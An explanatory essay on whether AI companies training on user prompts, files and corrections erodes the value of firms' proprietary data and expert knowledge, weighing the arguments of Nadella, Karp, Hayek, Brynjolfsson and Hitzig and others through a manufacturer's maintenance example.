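# Do AI Systems Trained on User Inputs Erode the Value of Proprietary Data and Specialised Knowledge?

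## What makes private data and expertise valuable, and how they can lose value

Proprietary data consists of records that one firm holds and others cannot freely obtain, such as transactions, source code, client files and factory failure logs. Specialised knowledge is skill, judgement and method that few people or firms have, written down or not. People now submit both to AI systems every day, because to get useful work from a chatbot or coding assistant they have to give it the material they are working on. Some companies that run these systems train later models on what users submit. People disagree about whether this practice lowers the value of private data and expertise, and the disagreement is hard to follow without first separating the ways private knowledge can lose value.

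*Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026), a guide for companies negotiating with technology vendors, describes a hypothetical manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records, along with its operating manuals, exception logs and troubleshooting playbooks. The manufacturer also employs engineers who can tell from those records what is about to break.

Real records of this kind often lack detail. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) used a month of maintenance orders from a rice-processing plant. A typical entry is a line of at most 40 characters, such as "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng", meaning that someone changed a bearing on the parboiling dryer's elevator. The export lists the parts and their cost but mostly leaves out the symptom, the root cause and the fix. One elevator had three orders that month, and nothing in the file linked them as a single recurring fault.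 Somebody who had stood next to the machine would have linked them, which is why, as Raj puts it, diagnostic knowledge stays with senior technicians and leaves when they do. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes the same problem in oil, gas and power generation, where decades of operating experience often exist only in the heads of senior staff.

Some of those engineers' knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it without being able to state it fully. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". This long protected experts, since nobody could copy what they could not explain, but the protection may be weaker now. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used 700 conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply from a novice tutor and a better one from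 an expert. They had GPT-4o study examples and write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. Novices given those steps came closer to expert quality than novices given the steps that expert tutors had described in interviews. GPT-4o also graded the replies, though experienced tutors checked a sample of the grades.

Although tutoring is very different from work with bearings, the experiment suggests that a record of what experts did can contain more of their tacit knowledge than they can put into words. The manufacturer's data and its engineers' judgement are therefore less separate than they seem. Much depends on whether the record captures the experts' decisions, and Raj's work orders, which leave the cause blank, capture few of them.

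### Why private value rests on exclusivity

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. An hour of an accountant's time is rival. Information is not, as Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, stress: a million labelled images can train any number of systems at once and remain a million labelled images. In the simplest version of their model, a firm's output is

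Y = D^η × L

where L is labour, D is the data the firm can use, and η measures how much data matters. If the firm doubles its labour alone, output doubles. If it doubles labour and data together, output grows by a factor of 2^(1+η), which is more than double. And since every firm can use the same data, an economy can raise D for all of them without producing anything new. Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that detects skin cancer: trained on images from every hospital, it would serve patients better than software trained on one hospital's images.

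The hospital or firm that holds the data may not want to share it. Information can be excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it, and a holder that fears rivals will use the data to displace it has a reason to do so. Sharing the manufacturer's failure records would help every plant in its industry, including its competitors', so the manufacturer would lose part of its lead. A loss of private value can therefore coincide with a gain to society.

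How well a holder can exclude others depends on the asset. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm can encrypt and monitor a large dataset, while engineers change jobs and take what they know with them. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes even data as only partly excludable, because it is easy to copy. The paper also describes a problem for sellers, since buyers cannot judge a dataset's quality without examining it, which gives them a chance to copy it. It adds that data does not wear out with use but can lose value when it is copied or goes out of date.

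Exclusivity protects both facts that rivals don't know and abilities they don't have. The fact that a certain supplier's bearings fail early, for instance, has value until a rival learns it. In Brown's example, a competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a machine failed at 3:17 p.m. on some Tuesday, but might gain enormously from learning which combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a failure three weeks ahead. Such a pattern is a fact that someone could steal, but it also provides an ability that rivals could develop independently.

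Private data can also lose value when competitors train a model together without sharing their records, as research on predicting machine failures shows. Machines are built not to fail, so any single firm has few failures to learn from, and *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (2025) notes that airlines are reluctant to pool their data. *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (Yang, Weller and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that doesn't require pooling. A central server sends the same model to every participant. Each participant trains it on its own sensor and failure records and returns only the adjusted model, and the server averages the results and sends the average out again. On four standard sets of turbofan-engine data, divided up to imitate separate firms, the joint model consistently predicted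 failures better than models that participants trained alone, and about as well as a model trained on all the records in one place. A manufacturer whose lead depends on having seen more failures than anyone else could therefore lose it to a group of smaller rivals who cooperate in this way, even if it keeps its own data private.

### How a language model is built, and what counts as training on a file

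The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models. Each is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Training uses data to change the weights, and happens in stages.

1. Pretraining. The developer collects a huge body of text, breaks it into fragments called tokens, and has the model predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct tokens become more likely. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Claude Opus 5, puts the text used for training at more than ten trillion tokens.
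2. Learning from human feedback. People compare alternative answers and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the weights towards answers of the preferred kind. In the system card for its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes engaging workers through outside platforms to make such choices, among other tasks.
3. Learning from tasks with a score. The model attempts problems whose results a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests, and the developer strengthens whatever led to high scores.

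The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, according to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*. This matters for user data. One firm's prompts contain very little text compared with the public web, but a real request followed by an expert's verdict on the answer closely resembles the material that developers pay people to produce for post-training.

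When an engineer uploads the failure records and asks a question, none of this happens. The software places the file's text before the question, the model computes an answer from both, and its weights don't change. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about worked examples in a prompt, from which a model can learn a new task without any update to its parameters. If the engineer starts a new conversation the next day, the model has no access to the file unless the software supplies it again.

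The company that runs the model may have kept a copy, however, and it can train on that copy later. Storing data is separate from reading it or training on it, and has its own rules. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, for example, the company keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, and it leaves conversations the user deletes out of future training. Deleting a conversation does not reverse changes that training has already made to the model's weights.

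"User inputs" covers everything a user submits, which is a good deal more than typed questions. The manufacturer's staff might supply:

- text they type or paste, such as an alarm log or a description of a noise;
- whole files, such as a year of work orders;
- connected data, for instance a maintenance database that the system can search for itself;
- context that the software sends along without anyone choosing it;
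- ratings, and the act of accepting, editing or rejecting an answer;
- corrections, such as "the bearing is only the symptom, check the alignment first".

Interaction data means a user's inputs to an AI system, together with the record of what the system did and how the user reacted. The code-hosting company GitHub, in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), used the term for the inputs, outputs, code snippets and associated context of its programming assistant, Copilot. GitHub's fuller list includes the code around the user's cursor, file names, the structure of the project, and the suggestions a programmer accepted or changed. It excludes private code "at rest", meaning code that is only being stored, but the same code can become interaction data once its owner works on it with Copilot switched on.

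For the manufacturer, the correction may be the most valuable item on the list because it supplies the cause and the reasoning, which the work orders omit. A senior engineer who spends an afternoon correcting a chatbot could reveal more diagnostic judgement than a year of exported records contains.

### Disclosure, substitution and capture

Disclosure is the loss of value that follows when a particular secret reaches someone else. This might happen to the manufacturer if an intruder copied the stored conversations or an employee of the AI company read them. It might also happen through memorisation, if training had stored a passage from the failure logs closely enough for the model to reproduce it and a competitor happened to draw it out. A leak need not be word for word. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (2025) discusses attacks that infer confidential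 properties of the training data when a firm has shared only the trained model.

Knowledge can lose value through substitution, when a model becomes able to do what the knowledge was needed for, even if nothing has leaked. Maintenance shows early signs of this. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,690 multiple-choice questions built from 118 rules that engineers had written for equipment such as chillers and boilers. Each question describes a fault condition and asks what the technician should do about it, a step that normally takes years of practice with the particular machine. Nine practitioners averaged 45% on a sample of the questions. The best of 29 language models scored 73.6% on the benchmark, and leading models correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that no practitioner got right. However, the models' skill was shallow in places. When the researchers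 reversed the conditions in a question so that the original answer became wrong, the top model still chose it 63% of the time. These results are for models from early 2026, and the weakness may not last.

Published engineering guidance, on which the rules draw, could account for much of what the models got right. Substitution can therefore affect the manufacturer even if it has never entered anything into an AI system. It can also start from the manufacturer's own inputs, in what Brown calls a "knowledge leak". The vendor uses the failure records to improve a shared model, which then helps other manufacturers spot the same problems earlier without seeing the records. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a reason to treat this differently from older commercial uses of data, such as forecasting demand. Firms can copy a trained model at scale, so what it learned in one plant can be used in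 many others.

With capture, the knowledge may be worth as much as ever, but the profit from it moves to the AI company that learns from the holder or competes with it. If the vendor turns what it learned into a failure-prediction service and sells it to the whole industry, the manufacturer becomes one of many subscribers to a service it helped to create. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has warned of a similar problem, arguing that a company cannot get good results from a model without disclosing the knowledge that makes its business distinctive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a similar bargain in the consumer market, where platforms offer a free or subsidised service and take rights over users' data in return, without stating the exchange. Whether the AI company can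 keep these profits depends on whether user data gives it a data moat, a lasting advantage from data that its rivals lack.

A safeguard against one of these losses can leave the manufacturer open to the others. If the vendor removes names and serial numbers before training, it protects the people and customers in the records, but the patterns that predict failures remain. Brown makes the same objection to contracts that let the customer keep ownership and require the vendor to delete the files at the end, because a shared model may already have learned from them by then. Many such clauses, like much of trade-secret law, were written to control who possesses and discloses information, and they don't cover what a system learns from it.

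A ban on training goes further, since it closes the route from the manufacturer's own inputs to a shared model, but it does not by itself stop an intruder from copying stored conversations. The manufacturer could add zero data retention, a term under which the AI company stores nothing once it has served a request, or keep the work in-house. Raj's system lets a plant send its text to a hosted model, run a model on its own network, or use fixed rules with no model. With either of the last two options, the work orders never leave the site. But if the in-house model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may run its weights on their own machines, a competitor can download the same model and benefit from any skill it has gained at diagnosing dryers.

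A ban on training also would not stop a vendor from taking over the manufacturer's maintenance business if it learned the trade from other customers or from engineers it paid. The manufacturer could ask the vendor to promise not to enter that business, but a vendor that kept the promise could still sell the improved model to every rival, and somebody could still steal the logs.

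## The case that learning from users erodes private knowledge

A firm that wants an AI system's help with its failure records has to show them to the system, and economists noticed long before AI that it is hard to show information without giving it away. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a competitive market would spend too little on research, partly because information is hard to sell. A buyer cannot know its worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". If a consultant describes her cure for a factory's bearing failures before she is paid, the factory no longer needs to pay her. If she doesn't, the factory has to pay without knowing what it will get. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a buyer cannot "unknow" information, so the factory can't return the idea.

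Arrow also wrote that the paradox would disappear if sellers could keep property rights over the use of their information. He thought the law could protect such rights only in part, because one item of information is so hard to distinguish from others like it. He added that using information productively "is bound to reveal it, at least in part", so a firm gives away some of its know-how by working with it, even if it never sells it.

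### Nadella's reversal

In *The Reverse Information Paradox*, an essay posted on X on 12 July 2026, Microsoft's Satya Nadella argues that with AI the customer, rather than the seller as in Arrow's paradox, risks giving knowledge away. He says the customer therefore pays twice, "once with money, and again with something even more valuable" (quoted by PPC Land). He expects the imbalance to grow, because the AI company learns more about the customer with every month of use, while "you learn very little about what the seller is learning in return".

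This argument is closer to Arrow's remark about productive use than to his paradox, because the manufacturer isn't trying to sell its failure records to the AI company and reveals them only by using them. His remark about property rights is also relevant, since a contract that stops the AI company from using what it receives would create roughly the right he had in mind. Nadella partly agrees. He writes that patents solved one aspect of Arrow's problem and that customers now need an equivalent. Much of his complaint is about terms of business. He objects that AI companies claim fair use when they train on public data, but restrict customers from distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and reserve the right to learn from how customers use the product.

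Four weeks earlier, in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, a post on his personal blog, Nadella (2026) had described a world where "models can continuously absorb the expertise of humans and organizations and commoditize it". He compared it to the outsourcing of the first phase of globalisation, when national output looked healthy while whole industrial economies were hollowed out. He predicts that loss of value for firms that leave the learning to their supplier. But if a firm also builds AI systems of its own that improve with its work, he expects its people's judgement and relationships to become more valuable as AI spreads. His test is whether the company could replace the general-purpose model it rents without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built up around that model.

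### Why a correction might reveal more than a document

Nadella calls what leaks "exhaust": the prompts people write, the tools their AI agents use, and above all the corrections people make when a model gets something wrong. In the July essay, he says it escapes "trace by trace, correction by correction, eval by eval". He says little about why these should matter more than files, but the manufacturer's case provides some reasons.

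Users' corrections record the mistakes a competent newcomer would make, which work orders and manuals leave out. A work order records that someone replaced a bearing, and a manual gives the approved procedure, but a correction pairs a plausible wrong answer with the one an expert preferred in the same situation. Corrections also show where the model is weak, since users have no reason to correct a right answer. An AI company that collected only corrections would learn what its model still needed to know, along with many of the answers.

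A tool trace records what an AI agent looked up, in what order, and what it did next. Over several months, a plant's traces might show practices that few firms write in a manual, such as how its engineers have their agent check the lubrication history before the vibration chart, and when they stop searching and shut the machine down.

An "eval" is a test that a firm writes to check whether a model does the firm's work properly. The manufacturer's eval might contain 200 old faults with their confirmed causes, and deduct marks for advice that stops the production line unnecessarily. It would show the firm's standards more plainly than anything else the firm owns, and a developer could train on it directly, because a program can score the answers. However, running the test on a hosted model sends over only the questions. The answer key can stay on the firm's computers unless the firm also asks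 the hosted model to mark the answers, so this part of the leak is easier to stop than Nadella's phrase suggests.

*Black Box Absorption* (Cao, 2025) uses the term "idea unit" for what user inputs carry: the smallest piece of an idea that somebody could act on. An idea unit is defined by what it lets people do, regardless of wording. One example is "If vibration rises after a belt change, check the alignment before ordering a bearing." An idea unit survives paraphrase, and copyright doesn't protect it because copyright covers expression, not function. Cao argues that people who work with language models have to turn implicit know-how into explicit prompts and critiques, which makes that know-how easy to copy.

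Some know-how is never typed into an AI system. An engineer who hears a fault and fixes it by hand gives the model nothing to learn from. Nadella says firms are risking knowledge in the economist Friedrich Hayek's sense, meaning knowledge of particular times, places and circumstances. That fits poorly with his conclusion, because competitors gain little from such particulars and much more from general patterns, as in Brown's example of the failing machine.

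### How the knowledge would reach somebody else

Cao describes how one customer's prompt can affect the answers other users get. The customer accepts terms that let the company use content to improve its services, and the system logs the prompt and the answer. Automated filters pick out some conversations for people to rate or rewrite. The company adds the cleaned-up results to the training data for a later model, which may apply the same pattern when it answers other users. The selection step matters most, because Cao expects novel and complex prompts to be attractive candidates for review. If that is right, a firm's tiny share of all the text an AI company receives is a poor guide to its share of what the next model learns.

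Cao pieced this route together from published model reports, hedges most of its steps with "may" or "can", and doesn't measure how much knowledge travels along it. Cao also argues that outsiders couldn't trace that knowledge, because a pattern absorbed into a model's weights carries no record of who supplied it. This makes the claim that models absorb private knowledge harder to refute as well as harder to prove, since documented cases would be scarce whether absorption was rare or was common but invisible.

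Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software for using AI inside armies, government agencies and large companies. In a CNBC interview on 1 July, he accused the leading AI companies of taking their customers' "alpha" (*Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'*, 2026). Investors use the word for returns above the market's, but Karp means the data, processes and know-how that give a company its edge (Nolan, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, 2026). He wants customers to ask their AI suppliers where they store data, whether prompts are secure, and "Are you going to enter our business?"

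Karp's evidence was what customers had told him in private. He also complained that customers get no value from the tokens they pay for, and asked why AI companies didn't charge a share of the profits their product creates if it was worth so much. This complaint is hard to reconcile with Nadella's. In Nadella's account, firms give up knowledge because they get useful results from the model in return, but a firm that gets nothing back has good reason to stop using it. The firm could still lose some knowledge during a failed trial, but the loss would be unlikely to grow month by month.

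*Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) makes the most careful case for the fear that AI companies will enter their customers' markets. In the process it describes, an AI company extracts information from a business customer's usage and builds products that compete with that customer. Dinneen and Vagle suggest that AI companies would do this because investors have valued them on the assumption of enormous growth, and taking over the work that customers do with AI would be one way to deliver it. They see software, law and finance firms as the most exposed, because what employees there type into AI systems is close to what the firm sells. Manufacturers might also become exposed if they rent robots that record how the factory runs. Dinneen and Vagle add that when many employees use the same system, the AI company could combine their inputs and learn more about the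 firm than any one employee knows.

They sort the possible pathways by whether the company acts openly or covertly, and by whether it trains new models in separate runs, as AI companies do now, or uses continual learning, in which a model's weights change as people use it.

| | Separate training runs | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | The customer agrees to let the company store and train on its data, for payment or because it cannot do without the model | The customer accepts a model that learns while its staff work |
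| **Covert** | The company breaks its promise, or finds a gap in it, and trains on stored data | The model learns from requests as they pass through, and no stored dataset remains |

Zero data retention, one of the manufacturer's defences, would not help against a future system with continual learning, because a model that learned during the request itself would not need a stored copy of the data.

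Dinneen and Vagle say it is unclear whether any AI company does any of this. They also concede that the decisive knowledge may be tacit and impossible to reassemble from inputs, and that competition between AI companies may leave none of them strong enough to force customers to share. Their best precedent does not involve language models. European regulators accused Amazon of using private data about the sellers on its marketplace to compete with them, and Amazon agreed to stop. Their other example, of start-ups losing out as OpenAI adds features to ChatGPT, is weaker because OpenAI could have copied popular products by looking at them, without learning from the start-ups' prompts.

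An AI company could also learn from its customers without training a model. In *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, Chavez (2026) answers OpenAI's statement that the models in its business product don't learn from customers' usage: "The models don't. The company does." He points to research in which OpenAI sorted 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations by task and job title and matched them against the organisations' financial results. A company with this information can see which tasks businesses rely on AI for, and has a good idea of what to build next. The research shows that OpenAI can see broad patterns, but not that it took any one firm's methods.

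Chavez draws a parallel with American newspapers, which he tried to warn in 2004 about handing their advertising space to Google. Google learned who read what and how much advertisers would pay to reach them, and advertisers could soon find the same readers elsewhere for less. Newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2022. Classified advertising also moved to free websites in those years, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from what Google learned. Still, the newspapers lost their position as the only way to reach their readers, a harm that didn't require any secrets to leak and that a focus on stolen secrets would miss.

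### The argument in five premises

Put together, these writers are making roughly the following argument.

1. Users submit knowledge that has private value.
2. The AI company keeps what they submit and uses it.
3. Training extracts the valuable part.
4. The result reaches the users' rivals, or goes into the AI company's own products.
5. The knowledge was valuable because others lacked it.

It follows that the knowledge loses value, or that its holder loses the profit from it. Disclosure, substitution and capture vary in how much they depend on these premises.

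| Premise | Disclosure | Substitution | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users submit valuable knowledge | Needed | Needed, and the model must have no other good source for it | Needed |
| The company keeps and uses it | Keeping it is enough | Needed, though continual learning would do without the keeping | Needed |
| Training extracts the valuable part | Needed only if the secret escapes through a model | Needed | Not needed if the company's staff learn from usage records |
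| The result reaches rivals or the company's products | One rival is enough | Rivals must be able to use the improved model | The company must sell something that competes with the holder or that the holder has to buy |
| Value depended on exclusivity | Needed | Needed | Needed in part: the holder must have earned more because few others could do the work |

Substitution is the hardest part of the argument to prove, because a model can also learn a skill from published guidance or from experts paid by the developer. Anyone who blames user inputs would have to show that the model would have been noticeably worse without them.

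Capture can happen without training, as Chavez's example suggests, but it requires limited competition among AI companies, which the five premises leave out. If several AI companies learned the manufacturer's trade and competed to sell that knowledge cheaply, the profit would pass to their customers.

Fish (2026), in *Alex Karp was right*, points out that AI companies guard their own models' outputs closely. This offers some support for the claim that training extracts the valuable part of a firm's knowledge. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to help train competing models. If a record of how Claude handles problems can pass on some of Claude's ability, a record of how engineers handle problems ought to pass on some of theirs. The comparison shows that this is possible but gives little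 indication of how much ability would pass, because the developers generated their exchanges for training, while a firm's employees produce theirs in the course of ordinary work.

The premise that AI companies use what they keep is more open to dispute, since the big ones promise business customers not to train on their content. Fish suspects that these promises don't cover the hidden reasoning a model writes before it answers. He compares this reasoning to a notebook that a consultant fills with a client's figures and takes home after giving the client a one-sentence answer. He infers the gap from what the contracts leave undefined, and has no evidence that anyone trains on the hidden reasoning.

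### The people who sound the alarm also sell the locks

Several people making this case stand to profit from it. Nadella advises companies to build private learning environments in the cloud, with software that lets them switch between models, and Nolan notes that Microsoft sells both. Palantir followed Karp's interview with a nine-point post telling institutions to hold on to their data and control their models' weights. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* calls the post a sales pitch, though it finds the core claim reasonable. Karp told CNBC that he was profiting from the complaint. Fish runs a data-platform company, and Chavez co-founded one that sells privacy software. *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Mark Ajzenstadt, chief executive of Limestone Digital, called Nadella's July essay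 the year's most important in enterprise AI and also "the most self-serving".

The critics' commercial interests don't refute their argument. A motive may explain why Nadella wrote the essay, but the premises are about what AI companies store, what training does with it and where the results go, and their truth doesn't depend on who states them. Cao, an independent researcher, had much the same worry the year before. The AI companies that promise not to train on business data also have money at stake. The critics' interests are also mixed. Microsoft has put billions into OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) notes that Palantir both cooperates and competes with the companies it attacks.

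As sellers, Microsoft and Palantir gain if customers believe that the leak is large and already under way, and that only new infrastructure will stop it, so those claims need checking. PPC Land points out that Nadella's July essay neither estimates how much value customers lose nor cites any research that does, and rests on the analogy with Arrow. The remedy needs a separate check, because a firm that moves its corrections from OpenAI's servers to Microsoft's still has to trust Microsoft. Some European governments have concluded that using Palantir also requires trusting it, and France's foreign intelligence service replaced it with a French rival.

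Microsoft is better placed than most to provide the missing measurement. With its customers' permission, it could train two copies of a model, one with their corrections and one without, and test whether the corrections made the model more useful to those customers' competitors.

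## Two opposing views: private knowledge stays valuable, or loses value for other reasons

Suppose Microsoft ran that experiment and found that customers' corrections made the model no more useful to their competitors. Two opposite conclusions would fit the result, and both have serious defenders. The corrections might be so particular to each firm that nobody else could use them, in which case the firms' knowledge is fairly safe. Or the model might already have learned the same things elsewhere, in which case the knowledge has lost much of its value and keeping it secret would not have helped.

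### Cheap intelligence and what it works on

In January 2026 Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box, wrote that AI models could do high-level work in nearly every profession. If every company can use the same expert intelligence, he asked, "how does a company differentiate?" According to The American Bazaar, his answer was context, roughly what a model has to know about a company before it can do that company's work.

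Economists would call context a complement to the model. Two goods are complements if each is worth more when used with the other, as cars and petrol are. When one gets cheaper, people usually want more of the other.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that correctly diagnosing a fault saves Brown's manufacturer $1,000. A consultant who charges $600 is right half the time if she sees only the machine, and 80% of the time if she also has the twenty years of failure records. Without the records, she would save the firm $500 on average, which is less than her fee, so the firm wouldn't hire her. With them, she would save it $800 on average, leaving $200 after her fee. The records are therefore worth $200 per fault to the firm.

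Now the firm can use a model that is exactly as good as the consultant and costs $10 per fault. It gains $490 per fault without the records and $790 with them, so the records are worth $300. The firm can also profitably use the model on small faults that never justified a consultant. Where a correct diagnosis saves only $100, the records add $30 per fault.

Cheaper models can't push the figure above $300, though. Once the model is worth using on its own, the records add

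V × (p₁ − p₀)

per fault, where V is the saving from a correct diagnosis, p₁ is the chance of getting it right with the records, and p₀ is the chance without them. After that only the gap between p₁ and p₀ matters, and a better model can widen or close it.

| Who diagnoses | Right without the records | Right with them | Cost | What the records add per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 50% | 80% | $600 | $200 |
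| Model as good as the consultant | 50% | 80% | $10 | $300 |
| Later model that makes more of the records | 60% | 95% | $10 | $350 |
| Later model that hardly needs them | 78% | 82% | $10 | $40 |

Levie's argument holds only if the gap stays wide. Nadella fears, in effect, that users' corrections will raise p₀ for everybody, while others expect p₀ to rise regardless of what users submit. Levie's argument also requires that competitors lack equally good records. If every manufacturer has them, they will all diagnose faults better, and competition will force them to pass most of the savings on to their customers.

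In *The case for context graphs*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, Levie says that AI agents work only when they have context, and that this context often lies in how people reached a decision, which many company databases don't record. Raj's maintenance orders, for example, name the part but not the cause. The obvious way to supply the missing context is for staff to explain their reasoning to the AI system, but those explanations are what Nadella's essay calls "exhaust". Levie therefore expects companies to be set apart by largely the same knowledge that Nadella thinks they are giving away.

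The owner of a scarce complement may not get the profit from it either. Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the data company Snowflake, said in February that the big model makers want easy access to every company's data, with everything else "just a dumb data pipe that feeds into that big brain". If customers deal only with the AI company and can't tell whose records improved the answer, the AI company is well placed to keep most of the $300.

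### What the owners of large databases tell investors

Verisk sells data and analysis to insurers, including all of the hundred largest property and casualty insurers in the United States. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual filing that American regulators require, property and casualty insurers sent it about 3.6 billion premium and loss records that year. Verisk forecasts each insurer's losses from the pooled records, and says its forecasts tend to be more reliable than those an insurer could make from its own data alone. In Verisk's *2025 Annual Report*, chief executive Lee Shavel argues that AI depends on good data and that Verisk's is "difficult to replicate at scale".

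Insurers don't publish their individual claims on the web, so a language model can't have learned them there. A newcomer would have to persuade the same insurers to share decades of records.

Still, Verisk is an odd example of private knowledge staying safe, because it built much of its database from records that customers submitted without payment. It also "mines" the transactions that pass through its software, using settlement data from its repair-estimating tool, for instance, to improve the cost factors in its models. Customers consent to this, but they are buying back a product made partly from their own records, which is close to the arrangement Nadella complains about. Few withdraw, perhaps because insurers founded the business themselves, as a non-profit association in 1971, and because each gets far more from the pool than it contributes.

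Thomson Reuters has to make a different case, because much of the content in its legal service Westlaw, such as court judgments, starts out public. The company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 1.9 billion documents and 36 million "editorial enhancements", which are summaries, notes and classifications added by its specialists, who produce another 1.6 million a year. On a results call in early 2026, the company told investors who were nervous about competition from AI that "professional-grade results cannot be delivered without this content and expertise". Its executives also say that much of the company's archive is undigitised and unpublished, as Li reported for Reuters, the news agency it owns.

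A model trained on the web can't reach the unpublished papers, but Thomson Reuters' own AI also can't use them until somebody scans them. The enhancements look more likely to lose value, because language models can summarise a judgment and file it under the right topic. Customers might come to pay less for the 36 million enhancements even if nobody copied any of them.

Both companies were explaining to shareholders why AI will not hurt them, so their revenues and share prices are better evidence than their assurances. The Verisk filing also lists the risks that contributors will withdraw their data, that free or cheap information will reduce demand, and that insurers will do the analysis themselves. Companies include almost every risk they can think of in these filings, so listing a risk does not mean the company expects it to happen.

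### Hayek's argument from time and place

A much older argument for the lasting value of private knowledge doesn't depend on secrecy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) disputed the idea that a central board could plan an economy. He argued that the knowledge the board would need never exists in one place but is scattered among people such as the shipper who earns his living by filling the empty journeys of tramp steamers, the estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities, or the worker who notices an idle machine.

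Hayek argued that these people can't simply report what they know, because a central office compiling statistics has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those differences. He also thought economic problems arise only because things change. A factory keeps its costs down through constant small adjustments to circumstances that nobody knew about the day before. He concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who learns the rest of what he needs from prices.

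Much of this also applies to a model trained on users' inputs. By the time a developer has collected a year of conversations, trained a model on them and released it, the opportunity to use such short-lived knowledge has passed. Training also blends many firms' cases into general patterns and tends to lose the particulars, as statistics do. If the manufacturer's engineers know that the dryer on line 3 has run hot since Tuesday's belt change, a model released next spring will do little to reduce the value of that knowledge.

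The rule that a hot bearing after a belt change suggests misalignment, by contrast, doesn't go out of date and also works in other factories. Hayek distinguished knowledge of general rules from knowledge of time and place, and allowed that well-chosen experts might be the best holders of general rules. His argument therefore supports the continued value of the firm's knowledge of its current circumstances, but not of its methods. How much this reassures the firm depends on which kind of knowledge earns its money.

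### The reply: AI makes local knowledge easier to move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens even the protection Hayek described. They describe three ways it turns local knowledge into something a firm can store and send. AI digitises old archives and operating records. It extracts tacit know-how from traces of people at work, such as transcripts and eye-tracking data. It also finds patterns that no person could have listed, as in fraud detection. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, can now work with detailed sales data from its stores.

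Their model has a headquarters and local managers, who could be running cafés. Each café needs ovens and a knowledge of the neighbourhood's tastes, and the ovens earn nothing without the knowledge. While that knowledge can't leave the manager's head, the business produces more if she owns the ovens, because she then has more reason to study her customers: her effort would still pay off if she fell out with the chain. Once the knowledge can move, headquarters can own both. With two cafés, a sufficient condition for central ownership to produce more is

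λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the return on extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could still earn without headquarters. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60%.

Headquarters may also have trouble keeping track of everything. With N cafés, of which it can follow only K, the condition becomes

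λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can follow ten cafés, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it follow all 100.

In this model, headquarters and the cafés belong to the same business, and there is no outside AI company. Headquarters gains and the café manager loses, because her bargaining power came from knowing what headquarters didn't. Proprietary data can therefore gain value while specialised knowledge loses it, because the firm's records now contain what only its staff used to know. But once the knowledge is in a form that headquarters can receive, it is also easier to send to an AI company.

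In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, Goldfarb points out that the knowledge could flow the other way. A franchise chain's headquarters has a lot of tacit knowledge about marketing and supply, while much of what the local café does is already in the franchise manual. With AI, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might not need the chain. On this account, AI threatens anyone who profits from exclusive knowledge, whether at headquarters or in a local outlet.

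Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that people still do better in some areas, including work that depends on touch or reading a face, and rare cases with little data. They answer that these advantages will probably shrink. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in slides also titled *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, say more bluntly that the objection "fights the premise of the workshop", which was about AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. Their conclusion therefore depends on AI of that kind. The slides list Hitzig's affiliations as OpenAI and Harvard.

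*Context Engineering*, an essay by a former Palantir employee who now works in legal AI, disputes a different assumption, that recorded knowledge is as useful at headquarters as it was on the spot. In one example, a start-up spent three years accepting risky contract terms to win business. A model that reads all those contracts will treat the terms as the company's standard, so it needs the lawyer who was there to tell it which years to ignore. The company must also keep paying for such guidance, because its business keeps changing.

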